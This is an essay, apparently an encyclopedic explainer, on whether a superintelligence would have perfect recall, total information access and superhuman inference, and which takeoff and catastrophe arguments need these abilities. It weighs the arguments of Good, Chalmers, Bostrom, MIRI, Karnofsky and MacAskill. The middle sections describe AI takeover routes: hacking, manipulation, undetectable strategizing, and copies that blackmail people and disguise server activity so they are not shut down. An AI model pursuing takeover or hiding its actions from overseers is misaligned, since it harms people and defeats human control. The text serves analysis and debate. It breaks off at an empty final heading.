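# The abilities assumed of a superintelligence: perfect recall, total information access and superhuman inference, and whether the assumptions hold

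## What abilities is a superintelligence assumed to have, and why?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have written about it since the early 1960s. Many of them describe a mind that forgets nothing, speaks every language, can consult anything anyone has recorded, and draws conclusions that no person could reach. This description is common; older versions of Wikipedia's article on superintelligence, for example, credited the first generally intelligent machines with "perfect recall" and "a vastly superior knowledge base".

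Each of these abilities is a separate assumption with its own grounds. A machine could have a flawless memory but poor judgement, or it could reason brilliantly but lack permission to read the world's records. Some of the abilities come almost automatically with digital hardware, but someone would have to supply the rest.

### Definitions of superintelligence

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far outdo "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one, which would set off an "intelligence explosion".

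In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans "in virtually all domains of interest". The Alignment Forum's online reference work, in an entry also titled *Superintelligence* by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, quotes his 1997 definition, "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which he meant to cover wisdom and social ability as well as creativity in science. Bostrom's "virtually all" and "practically every" would let a system with a few weak spots qualify, which Good's "all" would not.

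Bostrom also distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work they can divide. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, much as people can do tasks that are beyond other animals. Bostrom thinks that any one of these forms could eventually produce the others, but at first they suit different tasks. In the guide's example, someone who looks up a fact on the internet at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side finish only a little earlier than one.

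The most demanding standard is in *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, which requires an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. They use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. As a test for ASI, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. They fix the date because people with better tools are harder to beat, and a group with no limit on its tools could build an ASI and give it the problem. The Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold do not qualify because each excels in only one field. A single ASI could consist of millions of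 copies of one model.

All of these definitions concern results, and none mentions memory, languages or databases. Anyone who attributes these to a superintelligence therefore needs a further argument, based either on what the definition implies or on how the system is built.

### Four abilities and three strengths of claim

*Near-perfect recall* is the ability to retain and accurately retrieve whatever the system has read or experienced. Good recognized that retrieval is much harder than retention. By his estimate, a person cannot learn more than ten million statements in a lifetime, and a computer of the early 1960s could store that many without much trouble. He thought the "near magic" of human memory lay in recall, in finding the right statement at the right moment.

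The assumption of *fluency in every language* also comes mainly from Good. His machine would have to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also expected people to use it for translation, and perhaps to produce fine prose and poetry at high speed.

*Total information access* is the ability to consult all recorded and organised information. Good proposed a modest version, attaching a large and comparatively slow "multimillion dollar information-retrieval installation" to the machine. He argued that this would add little to the total cost.

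*Superhuman inference* is the ability to draw conclusions far better than any human. Good described reasoning as logic plus probability, and the ability covers both working out what follows from known facts and judging what the evidence makes likely. He noted that a chess program would sometimes beat a grandmaster merely because it had a trap stored among its openings, which would be a hollow victory. To tell inference apart from recall, he proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game. With 1,440 possible starting positions, memorised openings lose their value and the program has to work out its moves.

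Each ability attributed to a superintelligence can be understood in three ways. The weak reading is that the system is better than any human. The strong reading is that it comes close to the best that anything could do, and the unlimited reading is that its ability has no limit.

| Ability | Weak: better than any human | Strong: close to the best possible | Unlimited: no bound |
|---|---|---|---|
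| Recall | A phone that holds ten thousand numbers without a slip | A recorder that plays back any moment of any meeting it attended, word for word | A diary with room for every detail of an endless life |
| Languages | An interpreter who works in more languages than any person has mastered | An interpreter with a native's command of every language that has left enough material to learn from | A reader of a lost script that survives in one short inscription |
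| Information access | A researcher who gets through more documents in a day than a scholar does in a lifetime | A clerk with a key to every archive in existence | A clerk who can also report what stood in letters that burned unread |
| Inference | A chess program that beats the world champion | A noughts-and-crosses player who never makes a losing move, so that no rival could do better | A detective who names the culprit from a room without clues |

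A machine that satisfies Good's definition must have the weak form of recall, translation and reasoning in this table, because all three are intellectual activities. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar than the weak reading, because tens of thousands of experts together remember more and speak more languages than any individual. No definition of intelligence implies access to information, because being allowed into an archive is not an intellectual activity. None of the definitions implies the strong or unlimited form of any ability.

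Leading proponents of the idea of superintelligence reject the view that its abilities would be unlimited. The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for treating intelligence as potentially infinite and for expecting "virtual omnipotence" from it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, replied in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Bostrom says neither, and that people have a decisive advantage over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. Genewein and colleagues write that artificial superintelligence is "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list physical, computational and logical limits that would constrain it.

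*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) ends with a list of inherent advantages that might help an AI to improve itself. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, includes "omniscience (complete and cross disciplinary knowledge)" in the list. The words in brackets narrow the claim from the unlimited reading to something like the strong one, in which the machine would know everything that the disciplines know. This is still a large claim, and Yampolskiy offers no argument for it. The list also includes "near-optimal rationality", which is roughly the strong reading of inference. Yet he accepts that undecidable problems, those that no general procedure can settle, would stay undecidable for a superintelligence, and he does not think a machine must solve them to count as superintelligent.

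### The argument from digital hardware

The usual reason for expecting such abilities is that computers differ physically from brains in ways that look like advantages. Several writers have listed these advantages, and their lists overlap a good deal. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, sorts them into four categories: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human thinking that a digital mind might escape. Bostrom gives five advantages in hardware and five in software, in a passage from his book that AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Genewein and colleagues name six, all of which grow as computers get more powerful.

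| What changes | Sotala | Bostrom | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Greater serial speed | Speed of elements; internal communication speed | Input and output speed; internal processing speed |
| Size and memory | Greater parallel power; more memory | Number of elements; storage capacity | Working memory and memorisation |
| Durability | – | Reliability, lifespan, sensors | Independence from any one computer |
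| Copying | Copyability | Duplicability | Lossless replication |
| Sharing | Better communication; transfer of skills | Memory sharing | High-bandwidth sharing of experiences |
| Redesign | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | Editability; new modules, senses and algorithms | – |
| Unity of purpose | Perfect co-operation | Goal coordination | – |
| Human failings | Freedom from faulty heuristics, human-centred bias and socially motivated belief | – | – |

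The most quoted figures are about speed. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links carry them at the speed of light. Bostrom reasons that anything a brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to rely on doing a great many things at once.

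These are not ratios of thinking speed, though. Good expected computers to gain perhaps a millionfold lead in pulse rate and still thought that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", precisely because the brain is. Bostrom, too, wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power compared favourably with that of digital computers. And parallel hardware has a well-known drawback, which Sotala expresses with Amdahl's law. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a task, and the rest has to run step by step, the task goes faster by a factor of

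1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If nine tenths of a task can be split among processors, a thousand processors finish it only about ten times faster than one. The extra processors can instead be used to work on a larger version of the problem. Sotala suggests that for a mind, this would resemble having a larger working memory, which would let it follow more trains of thought at once and weigh more considerations when making a decision.

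On these figures, the machine's advantage in memory is just as large. Bostrom puts human working memory at four or five chunks, and cites an estimate of about one billion bits for everything an adult brain stores. That is 125 megabytes, a couple of orders of magnitude less than a cheap smartphone held when he wrote. (Good's ten million statements come to the same total if each takes a hundred bits.) But Bostrom calls it misleading to compare human working memory directly with a computer's, and he doubts that people ever fill their long-term memory, given how slowly they take things in. Genewein and colleagues observe that today's language models, by contrast, can read several books in seconds, and that current systems have already shown the capacity to memorise large parts of the internet.

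The deepest difference may be that digital systems can be copied. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts digital computers with analog hardware that exploits the quirks of its own physical parts. What such hardware has learned is lost when it fails, and a successor can acquire the knowledge only by imitating its outputs, which is slow and painful, like education. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines. Thousands of copies can each train on different data, calculate how their internal settings should change, and average the changes, so that every copy benefits from all the data. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, gives this as the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

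Bostrom extends the idea to a billion copies that synchronise their databases every hour. He adds that the minds must store what they know in a common format, which copies of one system do but unrelated systems may not. Genewein and colleagues note that records of someone else's experience can be insufficient for learning how to act, because they show what that agent did and what resulted, but not what would have happened if it had acted differently.

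A digital mind that could rewrite its own algorithms might make large gains. Sotala points to a production-planning benchmark on which computers improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. A digital mind might also be free of human biases. Sotala notes that people of higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that some bias comes from limited computing power. But he concedes that nearly all the advantages outside hardware and copying depend on minds being easy enough to modify, and that intelligence may turn out to be a "swiss army knife" of special tricks with no compact theory behind it. This caveat is pressing for neural networks, because anyone with the file can change the numbers in a trained network, but knowing which changes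 would improve it is far harder.

Two of the four abilities, command of languages and access to the world's information, have no row in the table, and none of the inventories lists either as an advantage of being digital. Yampolskiy cites Sotala in support of his own list, but nothing in Sotala's four categories is equivalent to complete knowledge of all disciplines. The closest item is the transfer of skills from one mind to another. At most two rows, redesign and freedom from human failings, concern the quality of reasoning, and both describe what a designer might achieve.

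### How a language model stores and uses information

Language models are now the best AI systems for testing these expectations, and they do not store what they learn as separate records that can be looked up.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The network converts the tokens into numbers, runs them through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again. A page of output takes several hundred rounds.

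Parameters are the adjustable numbers used in this arithmetic, and large models have billions of them or more. They start out random. In training, the network predicts the next token of a real passage, and the backpropagation procedure calculates how to shift every parameter slightly so that the correct token would have been more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network's parameters encode grammar, facts, styles and habits of argument that help it predict the next token. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* describes how OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that models with more parameters predicted the next word better, with the caveat that larger models also need more training data. Developers usually train the finished network further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

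Each passage in a language model's training data adjusts parameters that millions of other passages also adjust, so no separate part of the model holds a particular book. The model may reproduce a text verbatim on request if it appeared many times in the training data, but may retain almost nothing of a text that appeared once. It also produces a next token whether or not it has retained the relevant fact, so unless it has been trained to decline, it still gives fluent answers to questions beyond its knowledge. The result is what researchers call a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact.

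Once training ends, a language model's parameters normally stay fixed. Anything else the model can use must be in its context window, the text it can process at one time. This includes the user's question, any documents the user has supplied, and the answer so far. The next conversation starts without this text unless other software has kept a record of it. The context window is the closest thing a language model has to working memory, and it holds much more than the four or five chunks of human working memory.

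Retrieval works around the limits of both. The model sends a query to a search engine or database, software copies the results into the context window, and the model processes them like any other text. This is close to what Good imagined, a large, slow store attached to a faster mind. The store keeps its contents exactly, but the model receives only what its query returns.

### Which abilities follow from being digital

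Digital hardware makes exact copying and large storage possible. A computer can duplicate a trained model down to the last bit, including its mistakes, so if the model has a date wrong, every copy will have it wrong in the same way. A computer can also store the full text of every book its owner can obtain and reproduce any of them perfectly. This does not guarantee accurate retrieval from the network itself. The capacity to memorise that Genewein and colleagues describe is what Good called retention, which he distinguished from retrieval and thought was the easy part.

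Good suggested why a learning system might not retain exact wording. People remember what a text meant long after they forget how it was phrased, and he thought this was efficient because meaning takes less storage and processing than words. Training a network by prediction favors general patterns for a somewhat similar reason, since a pattern applies to many passages and a stray detail to only one. Near-perfect recall is therefore plausible for a system with a good external store and a good way to search it, but doubtful for the network alone.

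Being digital helps a superintelligence spread a language skill among its copies, but not learn the language in the first place. Once one copy has learned Finnish, every copy can have it, which no human school could match. But the first copy needs enough Finnish to learn from, and that depends on what Finnish speakers have written and recorded. A faster processor makes little difference for a language with few texts.

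Of the three assumed abilities, total access to information has the weakest support. High bandwidth lets a system take in documents quickly, but only once somebody has made them available. Hospital records, company source code and private letters are stored on other people's machines and protected by passwords and laws, and people have never written down much of what they know. Bostrom mentions that a machine could draw on millions of added sensors, but someone has to install them and consent to their presence. A superintelligence might buy access to closed archives, persuade people to grant it, or break in. That access would result from its other abilities, and assuming it from the start presupposes that these attempts succeed.

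Opinions divide over inference. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, to whom Yampolskiy's paper is a reply, used the example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that speed alone does not increase intelligence. Yampolskiy answers that a dog has a neural network much like ours and might learn to play decent chess if its training could last for thousands of years. He adds that intelligence tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher, and that an old Intel 286 processor fails at live speech recognition only because it is too slow. He admits that his claim about the dog remains speculation until someone can simulate one. The processor example is weaker than it looks. Extra speed can make a slow method fast enough to be useful, but it cannot fix a method that fails, so a faster 286 recognises speech only if a programmer has already written software that can do so.

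Digital precision doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. It guarantees only that the machine carries out its program faithfully, and a spreadsheet with a mistaken formula gives the same wrong total every time. Even rare errors make long arguments unreliable. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of a thousand steps has only a 37% chance of containing no error, however fast the machine runs. Checking can improve those odds a great deal, but the soundness then comes from the checking rather than from precision or speed.

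A designer would also have to free the system from human bias, particularly if it learned to reason from human writing. Yampolskiy's claim of "near-optimal rationality" is conditional on the machine not relying on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually work. Yet he also quotes his own earlier view that, on standard assumptions about computational difficulty, some classes of problem will only ever have approximate solutions. A machine would have little choice but to use heuristics on those problems.

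A machine's advantages in memory could even count against its reasoning, according to an argument that Genewein and colleagues attribute to N. Lawrence. He holds that people form deep internal models of the world because speech and reading are so slow that they must compress experience into abstractions to think and communicate at all. A machine that can take in and pass on everything in full is under less pressure to do this, and may never learn to, or may arrive at quite different abstractions. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human text already seems to produce models that can reason with human concepts, at least to some degree. They leave open whether those concepts are enough.

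## Which arguments about takeoff and catastrophe depend on these abilities?

People who warn about superintelligence usually claim that takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, could be fast, and that the resulting system could overpower humanity. Heninger and Johnson (2023) observe in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that discussions of the subject often tacitly assume that such a system's power would be practically unbounded. But the best-known arguments, when their premises are written out, assume far less.

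### The intelligence explosion

Good's argument of 1965 has four steps. The brackets show which ability each step needs, and on which reading.

1. Someone builds a machine that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities. (Recall, languages and inference: weak reading.)
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (None.)
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself. (Inference: weak reading.)
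4. Each new machine does the same, and intelligence "explodes". (Inference: weak reading, at a higher level each time.)

After the first step, the argument depends only on skill at designing machines. A machine that had this skill but very poor Finnish would set off the same intelligence explosion.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a more careful version. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

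1. There will be AI before long. (Human level only.)
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after. (Human level only, since people could make the improvement.)
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. (Inference, in designing AI systems: weak reading.)

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, unless a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention gets in the way. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument also allows for a slow takeoff.

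The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Making a brain emulation more accurate only produces a more faithful copy of the same mind, but engineers who use machine learning can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Chalmers expects at least one such "extendible" method to be available.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation improves on the last by 10%, capability grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he adds that even a limited gain in intelligence, combined with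 a large gain in speed, would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general quantity called intelligence. It needs one self-amplifying capacity, G, such that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems that have it. His example is programming ability. The argument also needs a capacity, H, that people care about and that rises once G has risen far enough. Near-perfect recall and command of languages would both come under H, as capacities an intelligence explosion might produce. How far such capacities would rise together is, he says, "a substantive open question". The link between G and H can be indirect, however, since a superb programmer who knows no Finnish might still write a program that learns it.

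Only a separate idea, the speed explosion, involves the unlimited reading. Suppose computer speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers, and the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Chalmers points out that the laws of physics rule this out. He claims only that speed and intelligence might go far beyond the human level before they reach physical limits.

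### Superpowers and world domination

An intelligence explosion is not yet a catastrophe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom adds the missing steps, which Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, sets out as a series of propositions before attacking them. In shortened form they are:

1. A machine works on its own intelligence, finds improvement easy, and undergoes an explosion. (Inference, in designing AI systems: weak reading.)
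2. The explosion gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. (Inference and languages: weak reading, by a wide margin.)
3. Its goals are unlikely to match human values. (None.)
4. Whatever its goals are, more intelligence will help it to achieve them, so it has a reason to seek more. (None.)

The second step needs a wide margin because being slightly better than any individual would not be enough for a machine to defeat a government, which combines the work of millions of people and may have AI systems of its own. But a machine could be far ahead of every government and still be nowhere near the best possible.

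Bostrom thinks the machine would gain and use its lead through six "cognitive superpowers". Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) describes them in everyday language, which makes it easier to see what each would require.

| Superpower | In everyday terms | Abilities it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Doing research on better AI systems | Inference |
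| Strategizing | Making better plans than people could, and attempting nothing they could detect and stop | Inference, especially about people |
| Social manipulation | Manipulating human psychology | Inference; the languages of the people concerned |
| Hacking | Breaking into software across the world | Inference; a network connection |
| Technology research | Inventing weapons that are cheap, quick to build and stronger than any army | Inference; scientific literature and experiments |
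| Economic productivity | Generating vast wealth quickly | Inference; access to markets |

Inference appears in every row, but perfect recall and total information access don't appear in any. A successful hacker or manipulator could still gain access to a lot of information.

The machine might not need all six superpowers at the start. *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, from a reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests several ways to make up for a missing one. A machine that is good at manipulation could persuade human researchers to improve it, and one that is good at hacking could steal enough money to pay them. This makes Bostrom's case harder to refute by pointing to one weak ability, though each workaround takes time, during which rivals can catch up.

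Bostrom expects intelligence to bring so much power because humans dominate the planet with mental faculties only slightly better than those of other animals. The same reading group raises a good objection. On Bostrom's own account, those faculties helped because they improved cultural transmission, the passing on of what others have learned. The decisive change may therefore have been in how humans stored and communicated information, and general intelligence may have mattered less than it seems. If so, a machine's ability to copy what it has learned would matter more than its reasoning.

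### A nation of fast thinkers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a wide audience, arguing that superintelligence would cause human extinction. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which they wrote with colleagues, sets out a similar argument step by step.

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level. (Inference: weak reading.)
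2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals persistently, because long, complex tasks require it. (Inference, in planning: roughly human level or above.)
3. Developers do not know how to give it the right goals. (None.)
4. With the wrong goals, it will have reason to remove people and will be able to do so. (Inference: weak reading, by a wide margin.)

For the last step, MIRI offers what it calls a minimum, an imaginary small nation of brilliant human scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal speed. Only their speed is superhuman, and their memory and judgement are those of very clever people. In the same essay, MIRI mentions that computers can have much larger working memory and storage than brains, but its example doesn't depend on either.

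*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, gives a calculation for the figure of ten thousand. Transistors are so much faster than neurons that a machine needing a thousand transistor operations in sequence to do the work of one neural spike would still be ten thousand times faster. This is an estimate of what hardware permits, and it assumes that someone has already found software that thinks as well as a person.

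At that speed, a week of calendar time contains about two hundred years of thinking. MIRI writes of two hundred years of scientific progress, which goes too far because experiments take time. MIRI itself concedes that a car a hundred times faster does not let anyone shop a hundred times faster, but replies that clever people find ways to need fewer experiments. Software developers at Google can test several designs a day, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations first. A very fast mind would plan every project the way space probes are planned, and would favour tiny machines or engineered microbes because experiments on them run quickly.

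*Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay in the magazine Persuasion, argues that no amount of intelligence will be enough to simulate how material objects behave in the real world, so designers will always have to build things, watch them fail and try again. That is probably too strong, since engineers already replace many physical tests with simulations. But nobody has shown that the remaining tests would be few enough for a machine to develop decisive weapons before people noticed.

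Yudkowsky and Soares do not require superiority in everything. They write in their supplement that strong superiority "on one or two dimensions" may be enough, and cite the Spanish conquistadors, who needed no larger brains than the people they conquered. They do not assume unlimited power either. *We'd Lose*, the online resource for their book's sixth chapter, lists among the book's topics the point that even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's story "That Alien Message" imagines far more powerful inference from little evidence, but the nation of fast scientists does not depend on such inference.

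Some of MIRI's wording is stronger than its evidence. *The Problem* says that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A commenter on LessWrong who accepts the general pattern calls this an exaggeration.

### Arguments from numbers

Karnofsky thinks that Bostrom's superpowers are unnecessary. He imagines an AI system that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. He calculates that its developer could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. This calculation uses an existing estimate of the computing power needed for training and running the system, and assumes that the system arrives around 2036. That many copies would be more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, and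 roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, or do research on how to run more copies on the same computers. Karnofsky stipulates that they all want to overthrow humanity, and asks whether they could. To keep people from switching off their servers, he says, the copies could recruit or blackmail people into renting property for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing their normal work. They could also wait, because if AI is profitable, people will themselves spread it through the economy and the armed forces.

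No copy in Karnofsky's scenario is better than a talented human at anything, but the whole population might well outperform the tens of thousands of experts whom Genewein and colleagues use as their test for superintelligence. Karnofsky may therefore still be assuming a superintelligent group, though not a superintelligent individual. His argument depends heavily on two advantages of digital minds, copying and unity of purpose, and he takes the second for granted.

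In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse also start from numbers, but their argument requires no hostile AI. They compare how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends. Gains in training and algorithms let a given amount of computing power run about ten times as many systems of the same ability each year, and the computing power available to run them grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends increase AI research effort at least 25-fold a year, which is growth of 2,400%, or 600 times the human rate.

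MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. If AI systems came to contribute as much research as all human researchers do, and current trends continued, the combined total would be about thirteen times as large a year later. They do not expect these trends to last indefinitely, and estimate that the largest training runs can grow by another factor of 10,000 before they meet limits such as power supply. They still project that AI research effort will grow by a factor of a hundred billion over the decade, even if AI research does not feed back into better AI.

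Their argument depends on human-level ability at research and continued growth after that, though they also expect systems to surpass the best human researchers, which would add to the effect. They illustrate how much quality can matter with a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on each move with advice from four world-class players. The example supports their point about quality, but it is a problem for any argument that relies on numbers alone, because large populations help most with work that they can divide.

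This table compares the six arguments.

| Argument | Inference | Recall and languages | Information access | Assumption that carries the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Weak reading, in machine design | Weak reading by definition, but unused | Technical knowledge | Every machine can build a better one |
| Chalmers | Weak reading, in one capacity such as programming | No special ability | Technical knowledge | Gains stay proportionate for many generations |
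| Bostrom | Weak reading by a wide margin, in strategic tasks | The languages of people it must persuade | Partial, with hacking as a way to get more | One system gets far ahead of all rivals |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | At a minimum, human quality at great speed | Human level | Existing science | Fast thinking soon yields decisive technology |
| Karnofsky | Human level | Human level | A remote worker's | The copies act together against people |
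| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Human level, in research | Human level | Existing science | Research effort keeps growing after AI matches people |

None of the six arguments requires the strong or unlimited reading of any ability, so a proof that no machine could be omniscient would not refute any of them. It would count only against particular scenarios, such as one in which a system cut off from the world works out an unbeatable plan by thought alone.

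### Does improvement keep getting easier?

More damaging objections concern growth. Bostrom expresses the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does most of this work itself, so that optimisation power is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, then how fast *I* grows depends on how recalcitrance changes.

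| As intelligence rises, recalcitrance | Rate of change | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion (1/*I*) | proportional to *I*² | Infinite at a finite date |
| stays the same | proportional to *I* | Exponential |
| rises in proportion to *I* | constant | Linear |

Bostrom uses the first case in one of his models. Benthall proposes the third, in which growth is linear and there is no explosion. He argues that a system will make the easy discoveries first and then have to search longer for each new one.

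Benthall then replaces the vague notion of intelligence with prediction, a narrower task on which hacking and manipulation both partly depend. He models a predictor that uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each hypothesis as data come in. Such a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are exact. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start from better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without data. Finally, it can get more informative data, which requires interacting with the outside world. He concludes that a system cannot improve its predictions very far by rewriting itself, and that people worried about AI should focus on who can access and store data.

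If Benthall is right, information access matters most of these abilities, and digital hardware does the least to provide it. But his argument gives little indication of how far a system could improve before reaching his ceilings. Perfect calculation is a limit for the unlimited reading, but a system could stay well short of it and still predict far better than any person. An AI with an internet connection and money could also obtain data and hardware, and Benthall recognises that their cost depends on the environment. In some fields, a system can generate its own data. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and surpassed every human player in three days. Unlike politics and biology, though, Go has fixed rules that a computer can simulate exactly. Benthall says that his argument is not decisive.

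In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues more broadly against sustained, accelerating growth. Ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending vastly more. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources run short. Exponential increases in computing power have tended to bring only linear gains in performance in chess, Go and weather prediction. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers' intelligence grew as much.

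Thorstad finds little in the existing arguments to outweigh this. Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis with a single comparison, between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of a field, when discoveries are easiest, is no evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was, yet unable to design a computer.

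Bostrom suggests that a system could make rapid gains by absorbing the Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it "has only taken us so far". But he accepts that research slows partly because people struggle to master a growing stock of knowledge, and that machines are good at mastering it. Excellent recall would therefore remove one cause of slower progress, but it would not make the remaining discoveries easier.

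Progress can continue as research gets harder if effort rises faster than difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a feedback loop can fade. The first successful office photocopier presumably helped its manufacturer's researchers, but it did not lead to explosive progress in photocopiers. For AI software to keep accelerating, each doubling of research effort has to at least double performance, and they put the chance of this at roughly even. Their main argument can hold without it. In semiconductors, an eighteen-fold increase in effort made up for more than four decades of falling productivity, and they project that AI research effort will grow by more than that every two years, even without a feedback loop. It is less clear whether laboratories and factories could keep up, and they expect slower progress in fields such as drug development that need slow or expensive experiments.

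The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites an assessment by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR, Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and AI itself is probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This is the kind of feedback that Good predicted. But the evidence covers about a year, and Thorstad is asking for reasons to think that acceleration will continue while intelligence grows by several orders of magnitude.

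If Thorstad is right about growth, arguments that don't assume an intelligence explosion still face three difficulties, which he also describes. First, a slower takeoff gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. Second, it is harder to explain how systems without superpowers could destroy humanity, when even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably not do so. Third, if the danger is further off, there is less reason to think that today's safety research will be useful when it arrives. Karnofsky responds to the first that rival AI systems offer no protection if they all side against people, but this again assumes that the systems share a goal. The third is somewhat weaker now than when Thorstad wrote, because AI has advanced so quickly.

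### Intelligence and power

Even a very intelligent system might not be powerful. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue, in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, that the word "intelligence" runs together two different things, capability and power. People owe their power over the world to their tools more than to raw intelligence, and AI is one more tool. Its effects will take decades, because businesses have to turn new methods into products and other people have to adopt them. (They also doubt that machines can greatly outdo people at forecasting or persuasion.)

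This objection applies directly to Bostrom's second premise, the step from great ability to world domination. It is also a reason to treat information access separately, since a system's owner can decide what it may read and do. *AI as Normal Technology* recommends safeguards including monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system automatically, and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access its task requires.

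But people can also hand over power. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a foreseeable future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The author asks what is normal about that. The human executive of such a company would keep formal control, but could exercise it only by overruling advice that had usually proved better than their own judgment. Karnofsky's scenario needs little more than this to begin. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people will keep effective safeguards when doing so costs them money, and no theory of intelligence can answer that.

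### What a sceptic should grant

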